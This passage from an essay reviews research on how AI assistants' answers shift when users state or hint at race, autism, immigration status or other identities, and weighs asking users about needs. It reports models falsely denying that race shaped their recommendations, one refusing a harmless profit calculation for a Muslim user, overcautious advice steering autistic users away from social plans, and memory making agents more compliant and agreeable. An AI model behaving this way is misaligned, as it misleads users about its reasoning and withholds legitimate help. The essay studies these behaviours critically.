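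OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect, but its help page gives no error rate. Even a fairly accurate system could misclassify many adults. If it flagged 90 of the 100 minors in the example and only 5% of the 900 adults, a third of the people flagged (45 of 135) would be adults. Those adults would then have to reveal more about themselves than they would have by answering a question, a complaint reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling the policy "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

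The case for guessing is stronger here than with wedding clothes. A minor who gets unsuitable content may be seriously harmed and has no reason to report the mistake, while an adult who loses some features will probably notice and can usually have them restored. OpenAI also tells users about the change, so they can contest it, which they can't do when an assistant silently recommends different films.

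But knowing that a user is a teenager only helps if the assistant then responds well. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, wrote about self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert to the parent. A 30-minute conversation on another account didn't trigger one either. The system didn't need to guess the user's age in these tests, but it still failed to act on the messages.

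## Whether a stated identity prevents stereotyped answers

Asking "Are you a man or a woman?" can correct an assistant's wrong guess about a user's gender, but the answer doesn't show whether the user is typical of that gender. In the wedding example, men who wanted a dress and women who wanted a suit therefore still got the wrong advice after the assistant asked about gender.

That example assumed the assistant knew exactly what men and women wanted. Even then, choosing the most likely answer for each person makes a group look more uniform than it is. Suppose 40% of a group would enjoy one film and 35% would enjoy another. An assistant that recommends only one film will recommend the first to everyone in the group, and 60% of them won't enjoy it. If the assistant also exaggerates the differences between groups, stating an identity can do more harm than the wedding figures suggest.

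Models sometimes stop accounting for a stated identity when later topics clash with it. The studies below mostly concern the opposite problem, in which the model infers too much from the identity.

### Universities and neighbourhoods

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, compared AI assistants' answers to users who state their race and users who only hint at it. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on choosing an American university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black", or the same phrase with Asian, Hispanic or White). Others hinted at it by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as a charity or a sport, or by using features of a dialect. They then looked up the share of students or residents in each recommended place who were of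 the user's race.

In all seven models, the recommendations shifted towards options associated with the user's race. The shift was largest when Black, Hispanic and Asian users stated their race. Mentioning charities, sports or other things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The models are now old, and included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5.

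The researchers also had the simulated users ask afterwards, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The table shows the average share of residents who were the user's race in the neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended.

| User | User gave no sign of race | User gave a sign, model denied its influence | User gave a sign, model admitted its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
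| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |

The denials that race played a part were often misleading, because the recommendations had still shifted. But the shift was usually much smaller when the model denied an influence than when it admitted one, and it was sometimes negligible. For GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users, the share was 11.18% when the model denied an influence and 11.17% when the user had given no sign of race.

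When non-White users stated their race, the models usually acknowledged that it had influenced the answer. When users only hinted at their race, the models did so in at most 7.7% of cases. This is an argument for asking, since users who state a fact about themselves have a better chance of finding out that it changed the answer, but asking doesn't make the answer less stereotyped.

A higher share of Black residents in the recommended neighbourhoods isn't necessarily a mistake. Some Black students want to attend a historically Black university, and someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" has asked the model to take race into account. No real person made the requests, so the study can't show whether the recommendations suited anyone. Two other results are harder to defend. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black were home to only 7.8% of the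 Black residents of the three cities, while those from Gemini 1.5 Pro were home to more than half. A user who wanted to live in a Black neighbourhood would have seen very few of the options from Llama. The models also attributed different interests to different groups in their explanations, tending to describe science and engineering programmes to users who said they were Asian and agricultural programmes to users who said they were Black.

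### Advice after "I am autistic"

Race may be relevant to where someone wants to live, but it is less obvious how a diagnosis should affect an assistant's advice on whether to go out for drinks with colleagues. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, listed 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as that they are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they had language models write 120 everyday dilemmas in the form "Should I do A or B?" They collected 345,000 answers from six models released in 2024 and early 2025, using prompts with and without a sentence such as "I am autistic".

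Mentioning autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The largest changes concerned social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline 74.4% of the time when they said they were autistic and 15.5% when they didn't. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining when users mentioned autism. Most of the models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences. Mentioning autism had little effect in dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

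The researchers' measure of the change divides the difference between the two rates by the larger one:

gap = |P(autism stated) − P(autism not stated)| ÷ the larger of the two

For Claude 3.5 Haiku and social invitations, this gives a gap of (74.4 − 15.5) ÷ 74.4 = 0.79. The underlying percentages are more informative, because the measure makes small changes in rare advice look large. A rise from 1% to 2%, for example, would give a gap of 0.5.

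Wohn and colleagues also had users state the stereotypical trait or its opposite, such as "I have poor social skills" or "I have good social skills". This changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations, so models can respond to a specific fact about a person, which is what a need question would give them. But stating the trait often had a different effect from stating autism. Across dilemmas, the correlation between the two effects averaged between 0.01 and 0.33, depending on the model. The models seem to have become more cautious in general when told a user was autistic, rather than simply treating "autistic" as another word for "introverted".

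The models had to choose one of two options, which real users rarely ask for, and the study can't show how often staying at home would have been the right choice for autistic people. But the increase from 15.5% to 74.4% would be justified only if most autistic people in these situations wanted to decline and most other people wanted to go.

### Support or condescension

Wohn and colleagues showed examples of such advice to 11 autistic adults in the United States and interviewed them about it. One participant appreciated the caution and didn't want a chatbot to push them towards burnout, but another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. A third thought the same answer made some sense. A fourth said of the cautious advice, "It's not helping you be you." Some participants found the advice helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

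The interviewees wanted different amounts of caution, so a developer can't resolve this disagreement by choosing one level for all autistic users. The assistant would have to ask something like "Do you want to go but feel nervous, or would you rather have a quiet evening?" The answer would be just as useful for a tired user who isn't autistic.

Even so, only one of the 11 said they would not mention autism when asking for advice about other people. Several preferred to describe the relevant traits, for example by saying that they think logically and struggle in social situations. This fits the case for need questions, since people who know how assistants treat the label may choose to withhold it and describe how it affects them instead. The sample was small, and the interviewees judged examples the researchers had picked, not answers to their own requests.

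### When the identity becomes the explanation

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in newer models. The researchers took about 1,300 social media posts by people in distress, most of whom had expressed suicidal thoughts. They removed posts that already mentioned an identity, added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of each remaining post, and gave the posts to six models. Nothing in the posts connected the person's distress to the added identity.

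The models mostly responded to danger equally well whatever the stated identity. Within each model, how often it recognized a risk of suicide and gave details of crisis services differed by less than two percentage points between marginalized groups, such as Black, gay or disabled people, and majority groups. But the explanation changed with the identity. For a writer worried about rent, recent surgery and a relationship, one model's reply mentioned financial worries after "I'm White", but replaced them in the same sentence with the writer's immigration status after "I'm an immigrant".

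Such replies were uncommon overall but less so for immigrants. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed distress to a marginalized identity in 4.6% of replies to one collection of posts and 8.7% of replies to another, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. For immigrants, the figures were 14% and 34%. Yet immigrants were among the least likely to get details from the models about a service meant for their group.

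The effect was largest in Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, the newest general-purpose models in the study, and smaller in older ones such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no reason to expect newer models to avoid the problem. More capable models may use more of the details in a request, including those that don't explain anything.

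Goel and colleagues point out that an unsupported explanation can be true, because discrimination does contribute to distress. Some users might feel understood, but others would find that the assistant had replaced their own account of their troubles with a story about people like them. The researchers recommend that models ask before connecting an identity to someone's distress. For example, an assistant could ask, "Is your immigration status part of what's worrying you?" This is a need question even though it concerns an identity.

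*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about mental health. When users said they were LGBTQIA+, the models often added emotional or social circumstances that the question hadn't mentioned, but when users said they were straight, the models largely treated it as irrelevant. The recommendations changed less than the framing, so comparing only the recommendations would miss much of the stereotyping.

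### Accuracy and safety

A stated identity can affect a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 that the user had one of 31 identities, then tested them on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In one example, a model tried to calculate the profit from renovating and selling a house but got the figure wrong. When told that the user was Muslim, it refused to answer, saying that the question promoted illegal activities.

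The effects differed between models. Almost any identity lowered GPT-3.5's score on the general knowledge test, while identities tended to raise GPT-4o's. The researchers summarized the variation as

PB = √(average of ‖f(u) − μ‖²)

where f(u) is a model's pair of scores for accuracy and safety when the user has identity u, and μ is the average pair over all identities. PB is zero if the model performs equally well for everyone. In the large open models, it ranged from 1.63 to 4.76 points. Some of this may be chance, since scores vary a little between runs anyway.

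Safety here means refusing harmful requests, and it can be desirable for a model to refuse some users more often than others. Models typically refused more often when told that the user was a minor. But a personal fact can also make a harmful request look innocent. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that remembered harmless details about their users complied with harmful requests more often than agents without memory.

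Questions about what a user needs don't avoid all such side effects. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that, across 13 models, giving a model a profile or memories of the user increased irrelevant personalization and excessive agreement, and narrowed its answers around known preferences. An assistant can overgeneralize from a user's past requests as well as from their group. For example, a user who once asked for Italian food may not want an Italian angle on every holiday.

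### Real accounts

The experiments above all used artificial requests. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang and colleagues had 800 Americans ask 13 standard questions from their own chatbot accounts in April and May 2025, with personalization switched on. Half used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, and half used Gemini. Each half had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

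The researchers had specified 22 comparisons in advance, either between men and women or between Black and White users, and most showed no significant difference. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. The women's cards tended to have lower annual fees and their neighbourhoods lower incomes, but these differences were small. Film recommendations hardly varied by group.

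The chatbots also missed chances to use identity in ways some users might have welcomed. Only 14 of 77 queer ChatGPT users were recommended a dating app for queer people, and only 6 of 189 Black users were recommended BLK, an app for Black singles.

The researchers then repeated part of the study without real accounts, using two methods from earlier research. In one, they added "Keep in mind that I am", followed by a group. GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White users. It recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no man, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of men and no woman. Gemini made nearly the same choices. With the real accounts, ChatGPT had recommended *Black Panther* to only one of 400 users, 200 of whom were Black.

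This contrast is good evidence that artificial prompts can greatly overstate how much stereotyping people encounter in everyday use. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution: the same model can answer the same question differently in a test without history and in the chats of two different users.

But the results from real accounts don't show that stating an identity is harmless. The standard questions didn't mention the participants' race or gender, and many accounts may have held no information about either. The field study therefore measured how the chatbots used any information they had picked up earlier, not how they would have responded after asking "What is your race?" and getting an answer.

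### What a reply tells the model

The experiment with "Keep in mind that I am Black" also doesn't cleanly test whether asking users about themselves prevents stereotyped answers, because the user both states a fact and tells the model to use it. Someone who writes this while asking for films presumably wants race to influence the list. The model therefore had good reason to take it into account, though recommending *Black Panther* to every Black user is a crude way to do so.

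A plain statement of identity can have a large effect even without the instruction "keep in mind". "I am autistic" changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice on most social invitations. "I'm an immigrant" changed a minority of replies to people in distress. In another part of the study by Wang and colleagues, introducing the user with a name typical of a race and gender produced larger group differences than the real accounts did. Adding the instruction probably strengthens the effect.

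A reply to an identity question falls between these cases. A user who answers "Black" has only done what the assistant asked, and may not want race to influence which films it suggests. On that view, the reply is weaker evidence that the user wants race considered than a volunteered statement would be.

However, the assistant's question is also part of the conversation that the model reads. People normally ask for a fact because they intend to use it, so a model that has learned from human conversations will probably use the reply. If so, "What is your race?" followed by "Black" could work much like a user's request to "keep in mind" their race, except that the assistant, not the user, decided that race was relevant. This seems the more likely outcome when the assistant gives no reason for asking. An unnecessary question could therefore cause the stereotyping that the assistant was trying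 to avoid.

The wording of the question might affect whether the model gives stereotyped answers. If the model asks, "This scholarship is only for women. Are you eligible?", the conversation shows that the user's reply is meant to establish eligibility. The model then has less reason to use the reply when recommending a subject to study, although it still could.

Researchers could settle this with a simple experiment that gives a model the same request for films and varies how the user states their race. The user could volunteer it in a plain sentence, introduce it with "keep in mind", give it in reply to a question with no stated purpose, or give it in reply to a question that states its purpose. If the question with no stated purpose produced lists like those after "keep in mind", developers would have a strong reason to avoid such questions. None of the studies described here made this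 comparison.

### The double bind

If stating an identity invites stereotypes, users could keep it to themselves, but the survey of 1,200 people by Wang and colleagues shows that this has a drawback for some of them. In the survey, which was separate from the field study, participants chose which of 20 requests, drawn from a set of 60, they would want a chatbot to personalize. They also rated their worry about generic and stereotyped answers from 0 to 10.

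| | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Worry about stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Requests for which they wanted their race (first two columns) or gender (last two) used | 16.7% | 11.1% | 23.0% | 19.9% |

Black respondents and women worried more about both problems. They may get a stereotyped answer if they let the chatbot use their identity, and an answer designed for somebody else if they don't. Wang and colleagues call this a *double bind*, a term they borrow from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, who uses it for choices in which every option makes people complicit in their own oppression. They also describe the two risks in legal terms, as direct discrimination (treating someone worse because of their group) and indirect discrimination (giving everyone the same answer when that answer serves some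 groups worse).

The results on universities and neighbourhoods support the second half of this argument. When users gave no sign of their race, the recommendations closely resembled those for White users. Other users therefore had to reveal more about themselves than White users did to get recommendations that reflected their background.

The survey may overstate how much people worry about generic answers. Just before the question about this worry, respondents read that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated and "Asian or White", and that default answers might suit this "mainstream user". Reading this could have raised the scores, particularly among respondents who didn't fit that description.

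Some respondents saw a chatbot with the face of a White woman called Kate, and others saw one with the face of a Black woman called Imani. Both Black and White respondents wanted more tailoring to race when the face was of the other race. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people mention their identity to correct a system they think was designed for someone else.

Black respondents wanted their race used more often than White respondents did, but still for only about one request in six. A chatbot that always used race would go against their wishes most of the time, and one that never used it would sometimes do so too. Asking what the user needs could ease this problem because it lets them decide for each request whether race matters. For example, someone looking for films can ask for Black directors one evening and a heist comedy the next.

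Asking users about themselves isn't a complete solution. If the default answer suits most White users, they can skip the question and lose little, while others have to answer it to get an equally good result. Better default answers can reduce that inequality because fewer people have to correct them. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest making the default content less Western and moving some of the discomfort of a poor fit onto majority groups.

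### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests the same users with an assistant that guesses who they are, one that asks about their identity and one that asks about their needs. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, comes closest. It randomly assigned 992 people to one of three versions of a chatbot and had them discuss their relationships with it on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them from earlier days, another could draw on the previous conversations, and the third had a summary of their answers to a survey on demographics, personality, life events and hobbies, which typically took 26 minutes to complete.

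People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make the chatbot seem more useful, competent or appropriate. After the first conversation, people with either personalized version were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. Information about the user can't be the whole reason, because the version with a memory had no stored information on the first day, only instructions to personalize.

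These results suggest that a long questionnaire may not be worth the effort. They don't show whether asking prevents stereotyped answers, because the survey mixed identities with other facts and the researchers didn't measure stereotyping.

A better experiment would first have people privately record what they wanted, such as a suit. Each person would then make the same request to all three assistants in random order, and researchers would compare the answers with the record. The researchers would need to report results separately for people whose wishes matched the stereotype of their group and people whose wishes didn't, because an identity question may help the former and harm the latter, and an average could hide that difference.

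### Saying what a fact is for

When an assistant needs to know a user's identity, developers have to limit what it does with the answer. They can have it state the purpose in the question, which may reassure the user and also becomes part of the text the model reads. None of these studies tested whether this reduces stereotyping, but detailed task instructions can. Goel and colleagues repeated their experiment with guidelines, written with a clinician, for acknowledging what people disclose, checking whether they are safe and directing them to help. The share of replies that attributed distress to a marginalized identity fell below 1% in both main collections of posts. The models also mentioned identities less often overall, so some users may have lost support that was relevant to them.

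General instructions to be fair are less reliable. Vijjini and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 8B that its reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity. The variation between identities fell from 3.53 to 1.84, but such instructions often made the model less accurate overall. A measure of variation doesn't reflect this loss of accuracy, because a model gets a perfect score if it does equally badly for everyone.

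The assistant can also show how a fact changed its answer. The easiest way is to ask the model for an explanation, but these explanations are unreliable. When users had only hinted at their race, the explanations often denied that it had influenced the answer. Models' answers were unreliable even about simpler facts. When participants in the field study had put their name in ChatGPT's settings, 39% of the time it answered that it didn't know the name. When they hadn't, it gave a name 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong.

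Explanations can also persuade people without improving the advice. When they first saw charts of how mentioning autism changed the models' advice, several of the autistic interviewees suspected that the advice was condescending. Some viewed it more favorably after reading a model's explanation, which gave reasons such as concern for the user's comfort. Those reasons may have been sound, but a model can produce a considerate explanation for a stereotyped recommendation.

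A comparison would be more informative. The assistant could generate one answer with the identity and one without it, then show the user what differs: "Because you said you're autistic, I suggested staying home. Otherwise I'd have suggested going for an hour." One interviewee recommended asking every question both ways. This would double the computation and give the user more to read, so it makes most sense when the two answers lead to different decisions.

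Users could also limit where the assistant uses a fact. Wohn and colleagues argue that the use of such information should be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. They acknowledge that the last two conflict, because more specific information takes more effort to provide. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* suggests giving users control over personalization in long conversations and building models that are better at picking out relevant details. Such models would spare users the work, but the autism results show that models were far from doing this well.

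Controls help only people who know about them. In the ChatGPT half of the field study, 68% of participants didn't know the chatbot had a memory, including 55% of those for whom it had already saved something. When they learned about it, 91% said they would use it. By the end of the study, after seeing how their own accounts answered the standard questions, only 26% wanted to keep it on.

Users also find it hard to write general rules. When the survey asked for instructions on what a chatbot should personalize, many answers were as vague as "Personalize where a unique response is required". In *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the study, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues found that only 14 of 1,200 people mentioned demographics. People more often named topics such as work or food, though the survey had used both as examples. Users would find it easier to decide how the assistant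 should use a particular fact. When a user mentions a diagnosis while asking about a party, the assistant could offer to use the diagnosis for this answer only, for all social advice, or not at all.
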